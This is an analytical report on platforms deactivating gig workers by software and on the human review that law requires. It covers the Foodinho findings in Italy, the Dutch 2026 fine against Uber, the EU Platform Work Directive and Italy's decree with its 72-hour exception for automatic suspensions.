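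For other accusations, the union's procedure gives an idea of what a serious review involves. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues spent six months in discussions with its staff and interviewed two organisers and a lawyer in depth. A field representative first talks to the driver for up to an hour, often in the driver's own language, to establish "the who, what, when, where, why". The representative also collects screenshots of messages and earnings. The union's lawyers then ask the company why it closed the account and try to negotiate. If that fails, a panel with a neutral member decides whether the platform had just cause. Staff said most cases settle before reaching the panel.

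The union reported more than 1,400 reinstated drivers and over $3.5 million in payments under the two schemes. The reinstatement figure is close to the 1,420 cases in the Seattle study, but that study counted all cases, including those the drivers lost. The payments matter because they are meant to compensate for unwarranted deactivations, whereas a platform may reinstate a driver simply because a new document has arrived.

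The lawyers calculate a driver's loss by dividing earnings from the previous twelve weeks by 84 and multiplying by the number of days without access. A driver who had earned $12,600 would claim $150 a day, or $16,650 for a 111-day suspension, before interest at 12%. The union's totals average about $2,500 per reinstated driver, so many drivers probably received nothing, either because the original block was justified or because they gave up the money to get back to work sooner. It is rarely clear from a settlement which reason applied, so even the payments are a poor measure of how many first reviews were wrong.

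The union used to spend two to three hours calculating losses for each case. FareShare, a tool built by Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, cut this to about two minutes by retrieving the trip data directly, and 178 accounts signed up for it in a three-month trial. Security warnings from the platforms frightened some drivers, and the data did not always synchronise. The lawyers also used the records to check what the companies claimed about a driver's trips. A reviewer at the platform could have made the same kind of comparison before closing the account, with better data and without needing anyone's password.

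### Inside Foodinho

Regulators can demand information that workers and researchers can only request. Garante Privacy, Italy's data protection authority, inspected Deliveroo's Italian company in June 2019 and Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery app in Italy, a month later. In 2021 it found that Foodinho had no procedures to secure couriers' right to human intervention or to let them contest its algorithms' decisions, including those that cut some of them off from work, according to Wikilabour (2021). A Milan court annulled the authority's decision, but Italy's highest court reversed that ruling, and the decision became final when the company did not pursue the case.

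The authority examined Foodinho again after the death of Sebastian Galassi, a courier who had a fatal road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery for the company. The app then sent him the standard notice that his account had been disabled. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) records the company's explanation that an employee had closed the account by hand to stop anyone else using it, and that the system had sent the message automatically. Staff had to choose a reason from a fixed list that did not include death, so the employee picked "other".

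In this case, a person made the decision and software wrote the message. Workers often infer from a curt, impersonal notice that no human was involved, but Galassi's case shows that they can be wrong. The fixed list of reasons also makes it hard for outsiders to judge a review, because a reason chosen from a menu looks the same whether the employee spent an hour on the case or two seconds.

The inspectors also obtained figures showing that in 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy (about 17 a day) and blocked 53,861 (about 148 a day). About 36,500 couriers completed at least one order that year, so the total for blocks must include repeated blocks or dormant accounts. Many blocks were for routine matters, such as an expired document, too much cash in hand or a missing training course. Software sent the notice, and an employee checked the courier's documents before lifting the block.

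Foodinho described its deactivation procedure as follows. A complaint or a periodic search of its data identifies possible misuse. The courier gets an email about potential fraud or another breach, and the account is suspended. If the courier answers within six days, the operations team reads the reply and either restores the account or sends a termination letter. If the courier doesn't answer in that time, Foodinho sends the termination letter.

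As described, this procedure is better than what the Amsterdam drivers experienced, because the company hears the courier before it makes the deactivation permanent. But the description mentions a person weighing evidence only when a courier replies. When a courier doesn't reply, an employee may do no more than send the letter after the deadline. Foodinho submitted an expert report to show that every deactivation needs manual action, but manual action doesn't necessarily involve judgment. Anyone assessing the procedure would first want to know how many of the 6,369 couriers replied, and how many of those got their accounts back.

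Foodinho conceded that the average number of deactivations in the inspection records was higher than the one its expert had used, but argued that this only confirmed the value of human intervention. A higher average would suggest the opposite, since the same team would have had less time for each case.

Platforms could make time for interviews, though. If Foodinho gave every courier facing deactivation the hour that the Drivers Union allows for an interview, it would need about 6,400 hours a year, or about four full-time employees. Interviewing couriers about every block would take about thirty employees, but blocks for reasons such as an expired document don't need an interview.

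Faults in Foodinho's app closed it during face checks, and the system recorded those attempts as failed. The company acknowledged that this could have led to unjustified blocks. An employee reviewing a block would have had no reason to suspect the app if the record showed only "failed". Foodinho stopped the checks in July 2022. It began testing them again in February 2023, first on 3% of active couriers and by mid-March on about a third, and planned to restore them for everyone. It had introduced the checks to stop gangmasters from renting out accounts to workers they exploit, and said it did so during talks with the authorities about that problem.

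Foodinho denied making any solely automated decisions, including with its "excellence score", which determines who can book shifts first. As evidence of significant human supervision, it cited employees who manually added places to a shift. Extra places may help a courier with a low score get work, but adding them does not involve reconsidering the score. Foodinho also argued that even if the score were automated, it would be lawful because it was necessary for the contract. That exception requires a company to offer human intervention, and the authority accused Foodinho of failing to do so.

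Italy's privacy authority fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) lists the standardised messages to deactivated and blocked couriers among the violations. According to QuotidianoPiù (2024), the findings on human intervention concerned the excellence score and the allocation of orders, where couriers could not have a person review the result. Foodinho also had to rewrite its messages and later got another 90 days to carry out the changes, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre.

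In February 2024, before the fine, Foodinho removed "bad rating", "many reassignments", "courier not moving" and "long delivery time" from its list of reasons for closing an account. It maintained that it had never used the first two in Italy. It also gave its outside call centre new instructions for cases in which agents disconnect couriers at Foodinho's request. In these cases a human closes the account, but Foodinho has already made the decision, so a courier who wants to contest it needs to reach someone other than the agent.

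### Chat support and the missing reviewers

Workers who want to contest a deactivation usually have to start in a chat window. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers and 21 other people with knowledge of the sector in India. Chat support was the most used feature of the apps but worked poorly for complicated problems, including deactivations. The workers wanted a deadline for their case to reach a human and considered chatbot-only support unfair.

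This is evidence that automated support can stand between a worker and a reviewer. The use of a chat window doesn't show whether software also decides the appeals. At Foodinho, human agents handled couriers' problems mostly by chat and email, so a courier typing into the app may well have been writing to a person. Language models can now write fluent and specific replies, so workers will find it even harder to tell whether a person is replying.

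The Indian workers thought that people allocated their orders and managed their performance, when in fact algorithms did. Drivers in Britain tended to suspect that a machine had dismissed them, while the company spoke of a team. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common the Indian view is, but workers can evidently be mistaken in either direction. Their testimony about what a platform told them is therefore better evidence than their testimony about who decided.

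This evidence includes almost nothing from the reviewers, who could describe the decisions at first hand. The researchers in Seattle questioned drivers, Worker Info Exchange collected drivers' files, and the platforms' accounts came from press offices and lawyers. The Italian inspectors came closest to a first-hand account when they had a head of operations and an operations analyst at Foodinho log in and show them the maps, the status of accounts and the list of reasons. If an inspector sat with the operations team for a day while it read couriers' replies, they could see which records the team opened and how often a reply changed the outcome.

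## The Dutch fine against Uber in August 2026

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000, and announced it four days later. The AP found that no employee had taken part in the decisions it penalised, which were temporary suspensions made before any investigation by Uber's Risk team and deactivations of drivers with low ratings. In the Amsterdam cases, Uber and the drivers had instead disputed what the Risk team contributed before Uber closed an account for fraud.

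The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. It added to the complaint a year later. The AP took the lead because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. According to CNIL, the complaint also covered other matters, and the AP had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for informing drivers poorly and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

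Early press reports such as CTV News' *Netherlands fines Uber 825m euros for suspending driver accounts* date the events to 2020–2022, but the official summary, the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, gives 2018–2022. The longer period includes the months when Uber told the Amsterdam court that two employees had to agree before it closed an account for fraud.

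When The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* appeared, neither the AP nor Uber had published the full decision. The announcement gives the AP's conclusions without the evidence for them. The AP's findings deserve more weight than a driver's suspicion because a regulator can demand internal documents that drivers never see, but outsiders can't yet check those findings.

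### What the software did

Uber's software monitored how drivers behaved on the road and in the app, and blocked accounts it flagged for suspected fraud. The Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, 2026) gives the examples of drivers who seemed to take unnecessary detours to raise the fare and drivers who seemed to accept trips they did not intend to complete. Both suspicions can be wrong, since a driver may take a longer route because the police have closed a street, or accept a trip and then get a flat tyre.

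The AP found that no person took part in the decision to block these drivers, though an employee might get involved afterwards. Uber says it did not permanently deactivate anyone suspected of fraud without human review, and it told the court in 2021 that blocked drivers regained access once they contacted an employee.

The software suspended drivers whose customer ratings were too low and permanently closed their accounts if the ratings stayed low. According to the AP, nobody at Uber took part in either decision. By that account, a driver with poor ratings had less protection than a driver suspected of fraud, who could expect a person to review the case before Uber closed the account permanently.

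The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. The official summary lists Article 13 of the GDPR, which sets out what a company must tell people when it collects their data. The finding seems to concern Uber's general explanations more than the message a blocked driver received, and the summary does not describe those messages for either practice. In 2023 the appeal judges noted that Uber's privacy notice mentioned automated deactivation for fraud, but a driver could have read that notice and still not known how the software recognised a detour or how long a block might last.

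### Uber's reply

Uber called the fine disproportionate. In a statement in Associated Press' *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), it said that the regulator had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that Uber now offers human reviews, "robust safeguards" and a chance to appeal. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a decision to deactivate a driver permanently. It also argued that few drivers were affected, since it had deactivated 126 across Europe for low ratings in 2021.

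DutchNews.nl's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) reports that Uber said it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone. That would imply that it once did, contradicting the "never" in the Reuters report. But the wording is too weak as evidence to count as an admission, because it is the outlet's paraphrase, and a journalist could easily have merged a denial about the past with a description of current policy.

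The figure of 126 helps Uber less than it first appears to, because it covers only one year of a period that ran from 2018 to 2022 and leaves out everyone whom the software suspended temporarily for suspected fraud or low ratings. The AP has not said how many drivers were suspended temporarily. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, which does sound absurd, but the calculation omits those other drivers. *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, on the first of the three fines that grew out of the French complaint, puts the number of Uber drivers in Europe at about 120,000 at the time of those infringements, so the 126 who lost their accounts in 2021 were roughly one in a thousand.

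Human review of so few cases would also have taken little time. At an hour each, one employee could have reviewed the year's 126 cases in just over three working weeks. If employees did review these cases, as Uber maintains, the company should be able to produce a file for each showing who closed the account and what they looked at.

### Disputes of fact and of law

The dispute over permanent deactivation for low ratings is a factual one about whether an employee or the software decided to close the accounts. Uber's records should show which. Nobody seriously disputes that permanently losing an account affects a driver significantly.

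The suspensions for suspected fraud mainly raise a legal question. In its reported replies, Uber does not deny that software imposed them, but says they were short. The Amsterdam District Court had accepted a similar argument in 2021, but the AP rejected it because a blocked driver cannot earn. The AP had already interpreted Article 22 broadly in its advice on automated decisions by public bodies, where it wrote that the term "decision" does little to limit the article's scope (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024).

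Both positions are defensible under the 2018 guidelines, depending on how long the blocks lasted. A one-hour block would support Uber's position, while a block that cost a driver a weekend's income would support the AP's. The court in 2021 had only Uber's description, whereas the AP had investigated, so a judge hearing the appeal may have better evidence of how long drivers waited.

Suspensions can be "usually brief" even if some last for weeks. If nine blocks in ten ended within two hours and the tenth lasted three weeks, Uber could truthfully use that description, yet 100 of every 1,000 blocked drivers would lose three weeks' work. The drivers who wait longest may well be those with the most complicated explanations, or those who write to customer support in poor English or French. A court would need to see the full range of waiting times.

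A third point of dispute is the size of the fine. Uber points to the number of drivers affected, while the AP calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of turnover, or 46% of the legal maximum, which is 4% of turnover. Under the GDPR, regulators must consider how many people an infringement affected, so Uber's argument is relevant, but judges can hardly assess it from the 126 drivers alone. The published summary does not break the fine down between the automated decisions and the poor information, so outsiders could not predict how far the fine would fall if Uber won on only one of them.

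Uber and the AP agree that the practices have ended. This may affect the size of the fine, but it does not make the earlier decisions lawful.

### Whether review after a suspension comes too late

Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, objected to automatic suspension, and PPC Land quotes her as saying, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Review after a suspension comes too late to prevent lost income. A driver whose account is restored on Tuesday has still missed Saturday night, often the best-paid shift of the week, and may have a car loan to pay.

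A hold can be defended as a precaution taken before the real decision, much as banks freeze a card after a strange purchase and ask the customer to call. Few customers mind, but a card freeze mostly protects their own money, and they can usually pay another way in the meantime. A platform's hold protects the platform and its passengers at the driver's expense. The harm varies because drivers who also work for a competitor can switch apps, but the software that imposes the block probably has no information about drivers' other income.

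Lawyers disagree about how much a later review can repair. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) draws the lesson that a company needs a human who can "step back into the loop" when people feel that automation has treated them unfairly. In the EU, that is good advice for a company that already has one of the three exceptions in Article 22. Without one, Uber would still have broken the prohibition, however good its later review. The law firm's advice fits Britain better. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, British companies can base automated decisions on their legitimate interests if they inform people and let them contest the result before a human. (The firm adds that this doesn't mean Uber's old process would have been legal there.)

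In the United States, a municipal ordinance would bar Uber and Lyft from removing drivers from the app without formal notice or an investigation, but a district court blocked it. Smith (2026) reports in *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* that unions and workers' groups asked an appeals court in September 2026 to lift the block.

When a reviewer clears a suspended driver, the platform could reduce the harm of late review by paying the driver's average earnings for the hours they were blocked, which is roughly how the Drivers Union in Washington State calculates losses. This wouldn't settle the legal question, because the decision to suspend would still be automated. But it would give the platform a reason to review suspensions quickly and to stop using rules that mostly catch honest drivers.

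### What a platform would lose by waiting

A platform loses almost nothing by waiting for a person to review a deactivation for low ratings. A driver whose average over several hundred trips has slipped just below the limit is no worse today than yesterday, so a few more days on the road will do passengers little harm. The platform can handle a complaint about dangerous driving separately.

Fraud is harder, because every hour of delay may cost someone money. Let *p* be the chance that a flag is right, *F* the hourly loss if a real fraudster carries on, and *W* an honest driver's hourly earnings. On average, waiting costs *pF* per hour and blocking at once costs (1 − *p*)*W*. Blocking does less harm overall only if *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *F*).

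If a driver earns €15 an hour and detours cost passengers €5 an hour, the platform should block the driver at once only if the flag is more than 75% likely to be right. In the earlier invented example of overturn rates, fewer than half of the flags from the first version of the software were right. But if a ring of fake accounts is taking €500 an hour in bonuses, the threshold falls to about 3%, and few people would want the platform to wait until Monday morning. A platform that counts only its own losses will block much more readily in both cases, because the €15 an hour an honest driver loses hardly appears in its accounts.

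Much of the money lost to detours can also be recovered. The platform has a record of the route and the fare, so once an employee has checked the trip, it can refund the passenger and deduct the excess from the driver's pay. After the Ola ruling, it could not safely leave the deduction to software. Trips that a driver accepts but never completes do more immediate harm because they leave passengers stranded, but a reviewer would often need only a few minutes to see whether this had happened once or twenty times that day.

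Different reasoning applies to deactivating a suspected impostor or a violent driver, because a few hours' delay could put a passenger in danger. The practices for which the AP announced the fine do not include either kind of deactivation.

The remaining cost is staff. At Foodinho's rate of about 148 blocks a day, spending ten minutes on each would take about 25 hours of work a day, or roughly five full-time employees. Some would have to work nights and weekends, when flags may come in bunches. Ten minutes would let a reviewer decide whether the suspicion was strong and urgent enough to stop the driver that evening, which is all that a temporary block needs. It would not be long enough to establish whether the driver had cheated, so that would be left to a full investigation later.

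Uber might argue on appeal that automatic blocks were necessary for its contract with drivers and that nothing less intrusive would have worked. That argument is reasonable for fast-moving bonus fraud. It is weaker for detours if a person could have reviewed the case within the hour, and it seems very unlikely to succeed for low ratings.

### No reviewer and a nominal one

The AP's finding concerns the absence of human review, which is much easier to establish than a review that was only a formality. If the system log shows that an account was blocked one second after it was flagged, and no employee opened the file in between, there is no need to assess whether an employee read it carefully. In 2023, the appeal judges had the harder task of deciding whether a review that Uber described was more than symbolic.

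For the same reason, platforms can learn little from the fine about how good a review has to be. A platform could respond by having an employee confirm each suspension with a click. Its log would then record a person's involvement in every case, but drivers would still lose their income. The risk is greatest when drivers are suspended for low ratings. To exercise judgment in these cases, a reviewer would need to see, for instance, whether most of the poor ratings came from a single fortnight when the car's air conditioner was broken.

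The published findings do not cover permanent deactivation for suspected fraud, which the Amsterdam drivers had contested. The AP may have lacked the evidence to rule on the Risk team's work or chosen the clearer violations, so the omission does not show that it approved of that work.

IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) predicts that regulators and courts will look to Uber's appeal for guidance on when a person really decides and when they rubber-stamp the software's recommendation. The appeal may provide that guidance, but only if Uber proves that an employee closed each of the accounts with low ratings. The AP would then have to argue that the employee merely confirmed what the software had found, and the judges would need to say what else the employee should have done. If the judges instead agree with the AP that no employee took part, they can uphold the finding without addressing rubber-stamping.

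### The appeal and the drivers' claims

Uber has appealed. On 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board said there was no final court decision, and Mills & Reeve mentioned no ruling in early November. The Next Web writes that such appeals go straight to the courts, but Uber first lodged an objection with the AP against the €10 million fine, so this appeal may also involve that extra step. Uber's challenges to that fine and to the €290 million fine were still pending in August.

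The fine does not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers request their data, is preparing a class action to seek damages for them, according to Sterling. Each driver's loss would depend on how long the block lasted and what they would otherwise have earned, and Uber holds records of both.

The foundation WIE International has a separate collective claim against Uber in the Netherlands over automated pay and ride allocation. It concerns drivers who kept their accounts but, the foundation argues, earned less because of software's decisions about every trip. If Uber concedes, as it did in 2021, that software makes these decisions, the court will have to decide how much they cost drivers but will not need to examine what a reviewer did.

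## Rules written to make the review real, 2024 to December 2026

In the Amsterdam cases, the judges asked under Article 22 of the GDPR whether a person had really taken part in each decision. The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, requires a human decision and adds rules about staff, reasons and deadlines. The European Commission proposed it in late 2021, and governments agreed on it at the third attempt in March 2024, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*. They had argued mainly about when a platform worker should count as an employee, and they left the criteria largely to each country.

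The rules on software also protect the self-employed, so they apply however that argument ends. The preamble to the Council of the EU's *Richtlijn van het Europees Parlement en de Raad* (2024, in Dutch) describes workers who often do not know the reasons for a decision made with software and cannot discuss it with a person or contest it. That description fits the driver with the 4.94 rating who contacted Uber more than 50 times.

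### Who must decide, and who can overrule the software

Under Article 10(5) of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract "shall be taken by a human being". The rule also covers any other decision that would harm the worker equally.

Article 10(5) is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR because it omits two defences. Under Article 22, a platform can argue that a block was too short to affect the driver significantly, as the Amsterdam District Court accepted in 2021, or that automation was necessary for the contract. Under Article 10(5), a human must decide even a two-hour suspension.

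The Directive also covers software that only supports a decision, as well as software that takes one, so a worker can demand an explanation even after a careful human review. The worker no longer has to prove first that the review was nominal, a requirement that left the fourth Amsterdam driver without an explanation.

Article 10(2) requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee the software's decisions. Those people must have the competence, training and authority for the job, including the authority to override the software. Platforms may not dismiss them, discipline them or treat them badly for doing that job, which makes it safer for a reviewer to clear a worker.

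The requirements in Article 10(2) apply to people who oversee and evaluate the system's decisions, but Article 10(5) does not expressly extend them to the employee who suspends a particular courier. A judge could still extend them, reasoning that an employee who isn't allowed to disagree with the software hasn't taken a decision at all. A platform could answer that lawmakers required competence and authority for the people who oversee the system and could have done the same for this employee, but didn't.

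Article 11 gives the worker four things:

- an explanation of the decision, oral or written, and a contact person with whom to discuss it;
- written reasons for a suspension or deactivation, at the latest on the day it takes effect;
- a written reply to a request for review within two weeks, "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated";
- correction of a decision that infringes the worker's rights within two weeks of that decision, or compensation if correction is impossible.

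The platform must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the software or switching it off.

These rights do not extend to "business users", an earlier EU regulation's term for people who sell to consumers through an online intermediary. A platform might try to put its self-employed drivers in that category. Uber would have some difficulty, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that its service was transport and not mere intermediation. A platform for cleaners or translators might have a better case. The excluded workers would still be entitled to a human decision, because the exclusion applies only to Article 11.

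A bigger limit is that the duty to correct applies only to decisions that infringe the worker's rights, and a mistaken suspicion does not clearly infringe them. If the contract allows suspension on reasonable suspicion, the platform could admit it got the facts wrong and still deny infringing the courier's rights. The courier would then need to rely on another rule, such as the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, or on dismissal law if she is an employee.

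### A courier suspended on 11 January

Suppose a courier called Marta works in a country that has copied the Directive word for word. Her phone keeps losing its connection, so she is often late marking orders as delivered, and software flags her for it.

- **Monday 11 January 2027:** An employee looks at the flag and suspends her account with immediate effect. Marta must get written reasons the same day.
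- **Tuesday 12 January:** She asks for an explanation and calls the contact person. The platform has to explain "without undue delay", which is not a fixed number of days.
- **Monday 18 January:** With a record of the lost connections from her phone company, she requests a review.
- **Monday 25 January:** If the suspension infringed her rights, the two weeks for correcting it run out.
- **Monday 1 February:** The two weeks for answering her request run out.

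The platform therefore has to correct its mistake a week before it has to answer the request that revealed it. The deadlines coincide only if a worker asks for a review on the day of the decision, which few will manage while they are still looking for evidence. The rule is probably better read as requiring the platform to check its own suspensions without waiting for a complaint. The platform will more likely argue that it could not have known of the mistake until Marta sent her evidence.

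If Marta gets her account back on 1 February, she will have lost 21 days of work. Reopening the account doesn't restore that income, and Article 11 provides for compensation only where correction is impossible. Article 18 separately guarantees adequate compensation for infringements of the Directive, but it contains no formula. Under the method the Drivers Union uses in Washington State, a courier who had earned €4,200 in the previous twelve weeks would claim €50 a day, or €1,050 for the 21 days.

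Marta can also ask for help earlier. A representative may request the review for her where national law allows it, and a union or similar organisation may go to court on her behalf. The platform may not deactivate her for complaining. If she shows facts that suggest it did, the platform generally has to prove it had another reason.

### How a platform could comply in form only

An employee who confirms forty suspensions with one click each arguably satisfies the wording of Article 10(5). The written reasons are only slightly harder to fake than they used to be. After the click, a language model could turn Marta's trip data into a specific and convincing paragraph even if nobody had thought about her case.

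She can use the review to test this. She has sent the platform new evidence, and a reply that repeats the first message without mentioning the phone company's record is hardly "adequately substantiated". A worker can compare the two letters without access to the platform's files. The test works less well if the software that drafts the reply has also processed her evidence.

In court, Article 21 should help her more. It requires that national judges be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, with suitable protection. In 2021 the Amsterdam judges let Uber withhold its staff's notes. Under the new rule, Marta's lawyer could ask for the case notes, the record of which files the employee opened, and the time between the flag and the suspension. If that time was four seconds, the platform would have to explain how the employee could have reviewed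 the case so quickly.

But the platform can disclose only what it has kept, and Articles 10 and 11 do not require it to log the reviewer's work. A cautious platform may record little, though this is risky, because the Amsterdam appeal judges ruled against Uber in 2023 for showing too little about its review. The Directive does not require courts to take that approach. It puts the burden of proof on the platform in disputes about employment status and, usually, about retaliation, but has no such rule for disputes about who decided to suspend a worker.

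The SCHUFA ruling could matter more here than under the GDPR. If a court treated a software flag as the decision, the platform would have broken Article 10(5), which reserves that decision for a human. Unlike under Article 22 of the GDPR, the platform could not claim an exception. No court has yet applied SCHUFA to Article 10(5), and the facts would be as hard to prove as before.

A platform can also give its reviewers authority but discourage them from using it. It might require a supervisor's signature whenever they clear a courier, or set a target of thirty cases an hour. The protection against adverse treatment would help a reviewer who was demoted for clearing too many people. It is weaker where the platform buys reviews from an outside call centre, like the one Foodinho used for some of its courier support. If the platform moves the contract to a stricter competitor, the reviewers lose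 their jobs, but they may find it hard to show that their decisions were the reason.

The contact person is the easiest requirement to meet formally. That person needs only enough authority to discuss and clarify the reasons for a decision, so an agent who can read out the file but cannot reopen the account may well qualify. Article 11, titled "Human review", requires a reply from the platform as a whole, but it does not require the reviewer to be a different employee from the one who suspended Marta. Studies of double-checks suggest that a second look adds little when the reviewer knows and shares the first conclusion.

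Some platforms may avoid suspending workers by having their software stop offering them orders. Marta's account would then stay open, but she would earn nothing. Lawmakers anticipated this when they included decisions "of equivalent detriment" in the rules. The practice is hard to notice, but a worker's right to take her data elsewhere can help. The platform must provide free tools for this and, if she asks, send the data directly to a third party such as her union, which can compare her offers with those of other couriers.

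At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment, with the involvement of workers' representatives. This evaluation should reveal patterns across many cases. If Black couriers fail face checks more often and reviewers nearly always confirm the failures, a serious evaluation would show this. A platform that only wanted to comply formally could report just the average length of a suspension.

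The evaluation doesn't have to include a test of the reviewers, such as planted false flags. Platforms also don't have to publish how many workers they suspend or reinstate. Article 17 requires them to tell authorities and representatives how many people work through the app, how many hours they work and what they earn on average, but it doesn't require them to report deactivations. Representatives may bring in an expert when the platform introduces or substantially changes its software, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for the expert. The expert could recommend planting false flags, but the platform wouldn't have to do it.

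### Italy's decree and its 72-hour exception

Italy put the Directive into national law with Legislative Decree 208 of 2 November 2026, which took effect on the Directive's deadline. According to LavoriPubblici's *D.Lgs. 208/2026* (2026), Article 9 requires that suspensions and deactivations be decided "exclusively" by a human being, and a decision made any other way is void.

Voiding a deactivation helps a courier more than a fine does. If software closed her account, the closure has no legal effect, and she should be able to demand access without first proving that she wasn't slow. She still has to show who made the decision. The word "exclusively" may help her argue that a reviewer's click is not enough, but it can hardly mean that the reviewer must ignore the software. The same decree entitles workers to an explanation of decisions supported by software, so it was evidently written for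 reviewers who use flags.

As an exception, the decree allows a platform to suspend an account for up to 72 hours to prevent fraud or unauthorised access or to protect safety. Open's *Rider, stop ai licenziamenti decisi dagli algoritmi* (2026) explains that this suspension may be automatic. The draft that the government sent to parliament in July, the Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831* (2026), had no such exception.

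It is hard to reconcile with the Directive, which reserves decisions to suspend for humans and has no exception for short or urgent suspensions. If the software blocks a courier at 6 p.m. on Friday, she could wait until 6 p.m. on Monday for anyone to look at her case, losing the whole weekend. The Dutch authority fined Uber for much the same kind of suspension. A platform might also try to impose a second hold when the first runs out, which would make the limit pointless.

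The exception may have more support in the GDPR. Article 22 allows automated decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and an Italian platform could argue that the decree provides both the authorisation and the safeguards. The platform could use that argument against a complaint under the GDPR but not against one under the Directive. The Commission could object to the exception when it checks Italy's law. A single courier would be less likely to defeat it in court, because judges generally cannot set aside a clear national rule in a dispute between private parties merely because it conflicts with a directive.

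The exception is fairly sensible for failed identity checks, however. The decree lets platforms compare a worker's face with data that worker supplied earlier, but not with other people's data in a database. If the faces don't match, someone may be using a stolen or rented account, and after 72 hours an employee has to compare the two photographs and decide. Three days without a reviewer are harder to justify for suspected detours, because the platform can refund the passenger later.

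Italian couriers get a written explanation within 15 days of asking for one and an answer to a request for review within 14 days. A courier who asked for both on the same day could therefore get the answer to the review a day before the explanation of the original decision. The courier would already have the written reasons for a suspension, though, because those are due by the day it takes effect. The staff who review a decision must have enough competence and autonomy to change or reject it, according to Key4biz's *Rider, in arrivo le tutele* (2026).

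The July draft would have treated a platform as meeting these staffing rules if its software counted as high-risk AI under the EU's AI Act and it adopted that act's measures for human oversight. Those measures are largely about building and using a system so that somebody can monitor and stop it. A platform could have a well-designed override function and still employ too few people to use it.

Fines for leaving the decision to software range from €3,000 to €10,000. They can reach €60,000 if at least 50 workers are involved and the breach affects something as important as pay or dismissal, according to Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all'algoritmo* (2026). Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in 2022. If inspectors treated that many automated deactivations in a year as one infringement, the highest fine would be about €9.40 per account, less than an hour of a reviewer's wages.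 In the draft, the fine for not answering a request for review applied to each worker, but the fine for automated decisions did not.

The GDPR's much higher limit should make up for this. Under Article 24 of the Directive, data protection authorities enforce the rules on algorithmic management as far as data protection is concerned, with fines up to that limit. Key4biz's *Più tutele per rider e lavoratori gestiti da piattaforme digitali* (2026) summarises the Italian authority's opinion of 17 September 2026 on the draft. The authority warned that it and the labour inspectorate might both punish the same conduct, and proposed a clause under which one penalty would absorb the other.

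Avoiding double punishment is fair in principle, but the choice of penalty matters. If the smaller labour fine replaced the larger one because the decree is the more specific law, a platform might prefer to be caught by the inspectorate. The Directive should prevent this, because it requires the GDPR's upper limit to apply.

### The states that missed the deadline

On 27 October 2026, The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) reported that no country had fully transposed the Directive. By late November, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Lithuania had joined them by the 2 December deadline, according to the Hungarian news site 444, which relied on a survey by EUobserver.

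About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted some parts. Human Rights Watch reported that eight, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November. Poland's August draft goes well beyond the minimum on employment status. It would impose detailed reporting duties on platforms and let the labour inspectorate reclassify workers.

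In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, attributed some of the delay to elections in Denmark, Hungary and Spain. She was more worried about Czechia, where she saw a serious risk that the government would use the Directive to reduce protection in other sectors. The Directive's clause against lowering standards might not prevent that, because it refers to the protection of platform workers.

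Other governments may be waiting for the EU to weaken the Directive. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it, and Human Rights Watch notes that the EU already weakened its corporate sustainability rules earlier in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reported that the Commission urged states on the day of the deadline to transpose the Directive "swiftly, fully and effectively".

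The Commission can now open infringement proceedings, which begin with a formal letter and may end with a fine. In 2025 the Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay in implementing the whistle-blower directive. That money went to the EU, and a similar fine would not compensate a courier who lost her account during the delay.

Until a worker's country writes the Directive into national law, she generally cannot use it against a platform, because an EU directive binds governments and not private companies. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive where the wording allows it, and in some cases she can claim damages from the state. Otherwise she must rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, under which the question is still whether a person really took part in the decision. Drivers in the Netherlands, where the litigation against Uber began, are in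 this position. A courier working for Uber in Italy has the new rights because they depend on where the work is done, not where the platform has its office.

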